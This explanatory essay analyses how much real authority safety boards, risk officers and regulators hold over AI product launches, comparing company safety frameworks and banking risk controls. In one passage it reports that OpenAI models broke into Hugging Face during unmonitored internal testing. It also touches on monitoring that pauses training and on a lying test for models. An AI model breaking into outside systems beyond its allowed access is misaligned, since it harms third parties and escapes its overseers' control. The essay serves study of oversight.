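# The power of risk offices, ethics boards and regulators over product decisions at AI companies

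## What real power over a product decision means

A product decision at an AI company is a choice to release, change, restrict or withdraw a model or feature. Executives make most of these decisions. Companies have also set up internal safety groups, board committees, trustees, risk officers and panels of outside ethicists to consider harm, and governments have added regulators. Companies point to these bodies when asked what would stop them from releasing a dangerous product.

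An organisation chart is a poor guide to whether a risk office, ethics board or regulator has real power over a product decision. A committee may have the right to refuse a launch but never know enough to use it, while an adviser with no formal rights may get their way every time because the chief executive trusts them. It helps to start with a real launch and look at who did what.

### One launch, from finished model to public release

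OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. That label comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. Roughly, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

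OpenAI both built and tested Astra. On 7 August, four weeks before release, it gave the first warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into its training, so they assembled 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two others that nobody had yet reported. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

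The recommendation comes next. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, one report on the test results and another on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, then decides whether to deploy and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee sees how the process runs, and the board may reverse the decision.

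In its account of Astra, OpenAI doesn't say who decided or what the advisory group recommended. It does say that it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and that only a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking features at first. A safety body may have insisted on these changes to what users got and when, or executives may have read the same test results and reached the same conclusion.

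Governments were among those informed about the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that the American pre-release review was voluntary and expressly gave the government no preclearance power, while the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had requested no changes. OpenAI could have refused if it had.

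The rules may soon change. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company maintains to satisfy Californian and European law, still referred readers to that older framework for the details of who decides on deployment.

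### Advice, veto, override and bypass

Three kinds of check come from outside the teams that build and sell the product. An independent risk office is part of the company, but it reports to the board of directors as well as to management and does not answer to product heads. An ethics board is a panel, usually of outsiders, that advises a company on the ethics of its products and sometimes makes decisions that bind it. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers. A board of directors can also have its own check, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, covers the whole company.

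A risk office, ethics board or regulator can give advice, which the person making the decision may set aside. A veto is a refusal that binds that person. An override is an executive's decision to go ahead despite an objection from a safety body or safety staff. A bypass is a launch that nobody submitted to the body that should have reviewed it.

An override leaves behind an objection, in a memo or at least in somebody's memory, but a bypass may leave none because nobody asked the body for its view. A body with a true veto cannot, by definition, be overridden, so an executive who wants to get around the veto has to avoid the body, withhold information from it or change its members.

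OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the company says plainly that leadership can decide without the group taking part and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The written rules let leadership override the group and do something very close to bypassing it.

A cancelled launch is not proof of a veto either. Later in September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the decision as the company's own choice. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision, but called it "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be making it. The result for users was the same as if a regulator had blocked the release, but a company that cancels its own launch can reverse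 that decision without anyone's permission.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at the start. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth, and either may fail. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. If she has learned the projects' value, she picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because an alternative chosen blind would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

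Suppose a release committee takes the boss's place and holds the veto. It has a 0.3 probability of learning enough to judge a launch for itself, and the product executives independently have a 0.9 probability of knowing enough. The committee decides on its own judgement in 30% of launches and accepts the executives' proposal in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. In the remaining 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, neither group knows enough. The committee therefore lets the executives settle nearly two-thirds of the launches it could have refused, without anyone breaking a rule.

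The same figures show how much the veto itself is worth. Keep everyone's knowledge fixed and give the executives the last word instead:

| Who knows enough | Share of launches | Whose judgement prevails if the committee has the last word | Whose judgement prevails if the executives have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | Committee | Executives |
| Only the committee | 3% | Committee | Committee |
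| Only the executives | 63% | Executives | Executives |
| Nobody | 7% | Nobody | Nobody |

Only the top row changes. The veto shifts control in 27% of launches, and it alters the outcome only where the two sides also disagree. If they would agree nine times in ten, that is 2.7% of launches. Aghion and Tirole make the point in general terms: who holds authority matters only when both parties know the consequences. (Those 2.7% may of course be the launches that matter most.)

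The committee gains more from its own knowledge when it and the executives disagree more often. In the simplest version of the model, the committee gets the outcome it would have picked in *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of launches, where *E* is the committee's chance of knowing enough, *e* is the executives' chance, and α is how often the two want the same thing. If *e* is 0.9, doubling *E* from 0.3 to 0.6 raises that share from about 87% to 92% when α is 0.9, and from about 62% to 78% when α is 0.5. A committee that trusts the product side has little reason to investigate for itself, and in the model it investigates less.

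Aghion and Tirole list what pushes a boss towards rubber-stamping. She may have too many decisions to make and too little time for each. The decision may also be urgent, and the sooner a product goes out of date, the less thorough a check she will find worth making. She also depends on what the subordinate chooses to tell her. He gains from her knowing more only if the share of his benefit he expects to keep under her choice exceeds his own chance of being informed. Executives with a 0.9 chance of being informed would have to expect to keep more than 90% of what they want, and otherwise they do better by saying little.

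The model fits a safety committee imperfectly. The boss in the model can pick a different project, whereas a committee with a veto can only say no or "not yet". In the model, nothing goes ahead when nobody knows enough, but a company racing its competitors may well launch anyway. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed boss can still protect herself if some projects would do her real harm and the subordinate can show her evidence that she can check. She can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal is not one of the harmful ones. A committee that knows little can therefore still influence the outcome, as long as missing evidence leads to a refusal.

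In Aghion and Tirole's model, more checking discourages the people being checked, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. They contrast this with monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing and closer checks improve behaviour. Safety review seems to involve both. Checking an AI system against a written threshold for hacking ability resembles monitoring. Judging whether a new kind of product will harm people in ways no one has listed is closer to the search for good projects, and there the loss of initiative is a fair argument against a very intrusive committee.

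### Four tests

Four questions turn all this into something one can ask of a particular body.

1. Is the body asked before the decision?
2. Does it know enough to judge for itself?
3. Can it refuse without anyone's permission?
4. Does it keep its post and its budget after refusing?

A formal veto settles only whether a body is allowed to refuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't refuse, but on paper the company consults it. The 2025 rules cover every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, and the group decides doubtful cases. It should also be well informed, since it receives both reports and can call for deeper tests or outside opinions. But leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects depends on the person who heard the objection for reappointment.

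A group that can only make recommendations may still have plenty of influence. If the chief executive lacks the time to study the test results and accepts whatever the group recommends, the group has the real authority for as long as the chief executive keeps deferring to it.

It matters a lot who informs the people overseeing a product. When OpenAI described the role of its board committee, it wrote that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. Directors who hear about a model only from the people who want to release it are in a weak position to disagree, even if they have wide powers.

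A team's posts and budget are the hardest things to check from outside. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't tell whether a team still exists, they have little chance of telling whether it lost posts or budget for raising an objection.

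### What a record without refusals shows

Suppose a review body has looked at 20 launches and refused none. Critics will call it a rubber stamp, and its defenders will answer that all 20 launches were fine. Simple arithmetic shows how far the record can settle this dispute. The numbers are illustrative, and the launches are assumed to be independent of each other.

Suppose a strong body would refuse 10% of launches and a rubber stamp would refuse 1%. The probability of approving 20 launches in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, for the strong body and 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, for the rubber stamp. Twenty straight approvals are therefore 6.7 times as likely from a rubber stamp, and someone who began with even odds between the two should now be about 87% confident that the body is a rubber stamp.

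But product teams learn what a strong body will refuse, so they fix problems in advance or never submit the launch. Suppose the strong body therefore refuses only 2% of launches. Its chance of a clean record rises to 0.98²⁰, about 0.67, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. A clean record then moves even odds that the body is weak to 55%, which is hardly any evidence. Aghion and Tirole gave the same warning about measuring real authority by how often a boss overrules subordinates. The count needs a correction for self-censorship, because subordinates do not propose what they expect to lose.

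A single refusal is much more informative. One refusal in 20 launches is about 1.6 times as likely from the body that refuses 10% as from the rubber stamp, whereas no refusals in 20 would favour the rubber stamp by 6.7 to 1. Evidence of what product teams changed before they submitted anything would also help, because a committee that teams fear influences products at that stage.

Outsiders often can't find out how many times an oversight body has intervened in a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), told Fortune (2025) that the committee can request that a release be delayed until certain mitigations are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

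## How a launch is approved inside the companies

The large AI companies publish the rules their safety bodies work under, so outsiders can read them even if they never see a safety body intervene. These rules describe the release gate, the steps a model must pass inside a company before launch. In most of them, staff test the model, reviewers consider the results, and a senior person decides whether to launch it. The wording shows how far that person has to listen to the reviewers.

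### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can make recommendations about a launch but cannot refuse one. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first puts a model through automated tests with preset warning scores. The group then reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it opens up a new one. If the automated tests leave doubt, the group can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

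The people responsible for this testing have recently moved. OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded its preparedness team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin argued that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. If so, the advisory group matters more than before, because it receives the reports on every subject.

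For a model at the High level, the group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises in the framework not to release such a model until the safeguards are good enough. But leadership can accept the remaining risk, and that right is consistent with the promise only when leadership agrees with the group. If the group finds the safeguards too weak but the chief executive considers them adequate, the launch can go ahead, arguably without violating the framework.

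An override would be hard to hide from employees, though. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, said the advisory group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomed the board's explicit right to reverse decisions because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. The 2025 version keeps that right but no longer promises the board reports at the same time as leadership. The board's safety committee, the SSC, may require reports from leadership, but its members must first know there is something worth requesting.

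### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and board

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how it carried out the policy. Staff reported on what a model could do and, where necessary, on the safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then made the launch decision together. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects part of the board, but the policy did not require them to get the directors' approval.

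Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager can. But Kaplan also helps lead the research behind the products, so he is less independent than a separate risk office would be.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now sets out the case for training or deploying its models in Risk Reports, which cover the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to a world that already contains competitors' models. But this requirement depends on the argument used in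 the report, so executives who believe that the risk is low in absolute terms can proceed without that approval.

Later revisions gave the trustees more information. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These changes give the trust a source of information other than the people who want to launch, but they don't let it block a launch.

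### Councils, executives and numerical limits

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires staff to write a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a point at which it could do severe harm without safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google DeepMind may not make the model generally available until the appropriate governance body has accepted the safety case. The February 2025 version mentions Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

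Read literally, this is a veto, since a model can't go on general release without an adequate safety case. But the framework does not specify which council reviews which safety case, or whether the chief executive or Google's management could overrule the decision. Senior executives also lead these councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

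Microsoft checks powerful models and sensitive applications separately. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff assess a model's dangerous abilities before and after adding safeguards. They send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. For a time, Microsoft also reviewed models through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel with OpenAI.

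Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central policy team, runs the sensitive-uses review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Reviewers then advise the product team and may set requirements beyond the company's usual standard. The review can catch harms that testing the underlying model would miss. For example, a model with no dangerous knowledge of biology may still be a bad tool for deciding who gets a job. The process is weakest at the start, because the office depends heavily on product teams to recognise and report their own sensitive projects.

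xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies more on numbers. One condition for deployment is that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when under pressure. The company also planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but the framework does not name a person or committee that must approve a release. Without one, it isn't clear who would refuse if a model failed, or who could waive the limit.

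### Meta's move from reviewers to software

Meta has one approval process for its most advanced models and another, which handles far more cases, for ordinary product changes. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team considers the assessment of an advanced model's remaining risk. The team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

The larger change has come in Meta's reviews for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human assessors used to check new features for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of dangerous content, and a feature could not reach users without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, May 2025) reported, based on internal company documents, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

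Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision. The software lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the team must meet, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those that raise new risks, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents that NPR obtained showed the company considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, though this doesn't mean it went ahead. Meta could reasonably argue that a person adds little to the thousandth review of a routine change. Software may also apply a known rule more consistently than a tired reviewer.

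The assessors could hold up a launch as a routine part of their job, which was unusual. They could also ask questions that were not on the form. Software that relies on a questionnaire has only the product team's answers to work from, and a team that has failed to notice a danger is unlikely to describe it.

### Who below the chief executive can refuse

The table lists the rules for releasing advanced models, with the dates of the texts they come from. Meta's product reviews and Microsoft's sensitive-uses review are separate from these rules.

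| Company and rules | Who runs the tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can set the recommendation aside | Is the board asked or told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety and research staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Told about the process; may demand reports and reverse decisions |
| Anthropic, May 2025, with 2026 changes to the board's role | Company staff | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, jointly | Told; asked if the case rests partly on marginal risk |
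| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Company staff, with some outside testers | Staff, through a safety case | A governance council | The council; a higher override is not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Company staff | Staff, through a deployment recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers or delegates | General oversight |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | The leadership team | Not specified |
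| xAI, August 2025 | Company staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Under OpenAI's rules, nobody below the chief executive can veto a release. Microsoft and Meta reserve the decision for senior executives. Microsoft allows it to be delegated, but the delegate has no independent authority. Google DeepMind's councils and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are the most likely to have a veto. Anthropic's May 2025 wording implied that the chief executive could not approve a model without the officer's agreement, but it did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. The officer's refusal might have been final, or it might have led to discussions with the board.

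OpenAI lets staff well below the chief executive stop some work during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. When the company is deciding on a release, doubt may put a model in a stricter risk category, but the chief executive can still accept the risk.

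### Rules that the company can rewrite

Even a clear veto would end if the company changed the rule that created it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for launches. A chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore accept the risk under the existing rule or approve a new one. The board may reverse either decision.

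When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said the older document remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its restructuring, called the new framework "watered-down", and a comparison of the two texts mostly supports that description.

Under the older framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework has a top tier for hacking with almost the same definition, but there OpenAI commits only to holding back deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI also says in the older framework that it "will work with third-parties" to test a model's abilities when it thinks a launch warrants this and suitable testers are available. In the newer one, it says that it "may" seek outside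 input. The older rules also cover significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer ones apply mainly to models it has released.

In other respects the newer document is broader. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the older framework's thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the older framework in 2025. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release, so the extra category adds little to the checks a model must pass before launch.

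The difference matters because OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the older framework, while, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI risks penalties under Californian law if it breaks the newer one. OpenAI's legal department decides which changes the newer framework needs and oversees them. Material changes go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker phrase than "for approval". OpenAI has 30 days after a change to publish it with reasons, so a new rule can be in force before the public sees it.

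In the April 2025 text, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when it announced the rewrite and Astra was already close to that level. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards just as it needed them. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safeguards for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

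Anthropic has changed its rules more often and explained the changes more fully. It had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in less than five months. Under the 2025 rules, the board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so management could not loosen the rules alone.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several instances in which it had not followed the first version of its policy exactly. It had completed one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned, and it amended the text to acknowledge this. Anthropic volunteered the information, and its explanation for the longer interval is plausible, since the delay had let staff test the model more thoroughly, but the company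 still relaxed a requirement after missing it.

Anthropic's amendment in May 2025 is harder to defend. Its ASL-3 security standard sets out how the company must protect more dangerous models from theft. On 14 May the company narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied ASL-3 to. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have been right about the size of the risk, but it changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

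The February 2026 rewrite made more fundamental changes. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes the targets in its new safety roadmaps as public goals rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

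Much can also depend on how a company interprets its own wording. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first reading. Its example starts with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity could easily fall short of that. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, and it may always have intended this meaning, but the company was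 settling a question about its own obligations.

### The case for changing the rules

The companies have a good argument for revising their frameworks, since they wrote the first ones with little idea of what they would face. OpenAI published its original text in December 2023, well before its models became so capable in hacking or biology. Its rules focused on release, but in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The company had not been monitoring those tests, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated the model, Constantin reported.

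Revisions can also require a company to give something up. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Anthropic's April 2026 changes gave more power to trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's argument about competition is more contentious. The company reasons that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully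 increase the overall risk.

The argument may well be correct about what one company can achieve alone. But it also removes much of the reason for making a promise in advance, because outsiders would want the promise to hold especially under competitive pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it made the change, though preparing early is at least better than amending the rules under that pressure.

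To separate rule changes that reflect what it has learned from those made for convenience, a company could let stricter rules take effect at once but apply looser ones only to models it has not yet begun to test. It could still correct a bad requirement, but it would not benefit immediately. Under that policy, Anthropic's insider amendment of May 2025 would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

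## Independent risk officers and internal auditors

AI developers write their own safety rules, and the people who apply them often also help build the models. Banks have a similar problem, because the staff who best understand a loan usually also profit from it. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators have pushed banks to have people outside a business unit judge its risks. Bankers call the standard arrangement the three lines of defence.

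### How the three lines work in a bank

A team that wants to lend money to a property developer, for example, is the first line. It earns the profit from the loan and is responsible for the risk. The second line is a risk function, usually led by a chief risk officer. It sets limits on lending and questions the team's assumptions, such as its estimate of what the building would sell for if prices fell by a third. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check whether the team kept to its limits and whether the risk function questioned the assumptions. They report their findings to the board of directors and don't approve loans themselves.

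The chief risk officer is part of management, but the auditors are supposed to be independent of it. Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that this independence matters because non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. They therefore need an ally inside the company who doesn't work for those executives.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY sets rules for chief risk officers at companies that own banks and have at least $100 billion in assets. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board (Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, 2023). The company must also keep the officer's pay and other incentives consistent with an objective assessment of its risks. A bonus based mainly on the volume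 of lending would probably not meet this requirement.

The risk committee must have no other duties, and its chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years. The chief risk officer must report to the committee at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports would be slow for an AI developer, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after first warning publicly about it.

Regulation YY does not give the chief risk officer a veto over a loan, and its section on the post does not specify who may dismiss the officer. Another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidelines for large national banks in 2014 that required the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's removal. The guidelines also made business units answerable to the chief executive and the board for the risks of their own activities, according to the CLS Blue Sky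 Blog (2014).

### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), tested whether a strong and independent risk function makes a bank safer. They studied about 70 large, listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 and gave each one a yearly score. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met. They combined these features using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to features that tend to occur together.

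Banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. Those that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

The risk officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Using the previous year's score helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because a board can stay cautious for decades. The comparison could also understate the officers' effect, since a bank that has just had a scare may hire a stronger risk officer while it still holds many bad loans. And the score measures the officer's standing in the company more than the reporting line, so it is weaker evidence for the particular arrangement in Regulation YY.

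The British bank HBOS had to be rescued in 2008. In *An accident waiting to happen*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found that the bank's lending divisions had far more influence than its central risk function. Successive risk directors had little experience of risk management, and they knew that their best chance of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank, so they had good reason not to make enemies in the divisions.

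Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although American rules required a bank of its size to have one. The Federal Reserve also found in its review that the bank had changed the assumptions in its risk models to make its risks look smaller, instead of dealing with them. The vacancy probably did not cause the failure, because the bank had bought many of the bonds that ruined it before the officer left. But the post was empty when interest rates rose and those bonds lost value.

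The evidence for the three lines as a complete system is even weaker. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the system reduces risk. In one survey, 75% of internal auditors said their organisation used it, which shows only that the system is popular. A survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perceptions are weak evidence that risk actually fell.

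Critics of the model argue that dividing responsibility among several people leaves no one really in charge. They also point out that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The uninformed boss that Aghion and Tirole describe has the same problem.

### Schuett's plan for AI developers

Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines anyway, mainly because he expects internal auditors to find weaknesses that everyone else has missed. The first line would be the managers who run individual products or research projects. Above them, a single executive, such as the head of technology or the chief scientist, would have ultimate responsibility for the risks, because Schuett thinks sharing that responsibility dilutes it.

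A chief risk officer would lead the second line, with help from the legal and compliance staff. Schuett would rather expand a company's existing risk team than create a separate one for AI. He advises against giving this work to the safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

That last piece of advice seems doubtful for the most advanced models. Critics of the banking model complain that risk managers often lack the skill to challenge the business, and at an AI company the safety researchers are the people most likely to have it. It might work better to keep them in the second line but move decisions about their pay and promotion outside the research organisation. The company would then have to find them a career path that doesn't lead back to the people they challenge, a problem HBOS never solved.

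Schuett gives big technology companies and research labs different advice about the third line, internal audit. The big companies already have internal auditors, but these mostly ignore the risks AI poses to society, so some of them should specialise in those risks. The labs would need to create an internal audit function, even if it began with one person. In either case, the auditors would report to the board and could test the company's safety rules. They might look for ways a product team could avoid a review, or bring in outside experts to attack a model and find what the first two lines missed.

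An auditor of this kind could tell the directors that a safety team had skipped a test or that a product team had left something out of its questionnaire, but wouldn't decide whether to launch the product. Meta's automated reviews seem like an obvious first thing to audit, because they rely on the product team's own answers.

Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors in other industries have a reputation for stepping in too late and siding with management. He thinks this depends on the people involved and how the company sets up the audit team. If so, creating an audit team doesn't ensure that it will be useful.

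### Who does these jobs in late 2026

Microsoft has the clearest claim to a third line, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* places its rules for advanced models under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight. Alphabet and Meta also have internal auditors, but neither company's launch rules give those auditors a role in reviewing models. When Schuett searched the big technology companies' securities filings in 2022, he found no mention of the three lines, and the smaller AI labs did not seem to use them either.

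The evidence for an independent second line is weaker. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group, and senior executives lead Google DeepMind's councils. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a say in launches, but co-founders have held the post. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish was the officer by November 2026. A year earlier, he had taken a role at Anthropic in large-scale model training, which would be a first-line job at a bank.

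None of the six companies' 2025 launch rules names a risk officer who reports to the board and stays out of research and product development, though a company could have one without mentioning it there. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign its safety chapter a reason to create the post. They agree to make an executive who does not also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring how they manage severe risks. They also agree to assign somebody, such as a head of internal audit, to check their risk management. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

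By signing, a company promises to fill these roles. Outsiders can't learn from the signature who sets the risk officer's pay, who can dismiss the officer, or whether the officer has ever disagreed with a launch.

### Outside evaluators as substitute auditors

AI companies have been quicker to bring in outsiders than to set up internal audit. Schuett sees external audit as a supplement to internal audit because outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Anthropic has tried to reduce all three problems by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

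On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent and own no shares in the company they assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR took no payment for an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic that autumn but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

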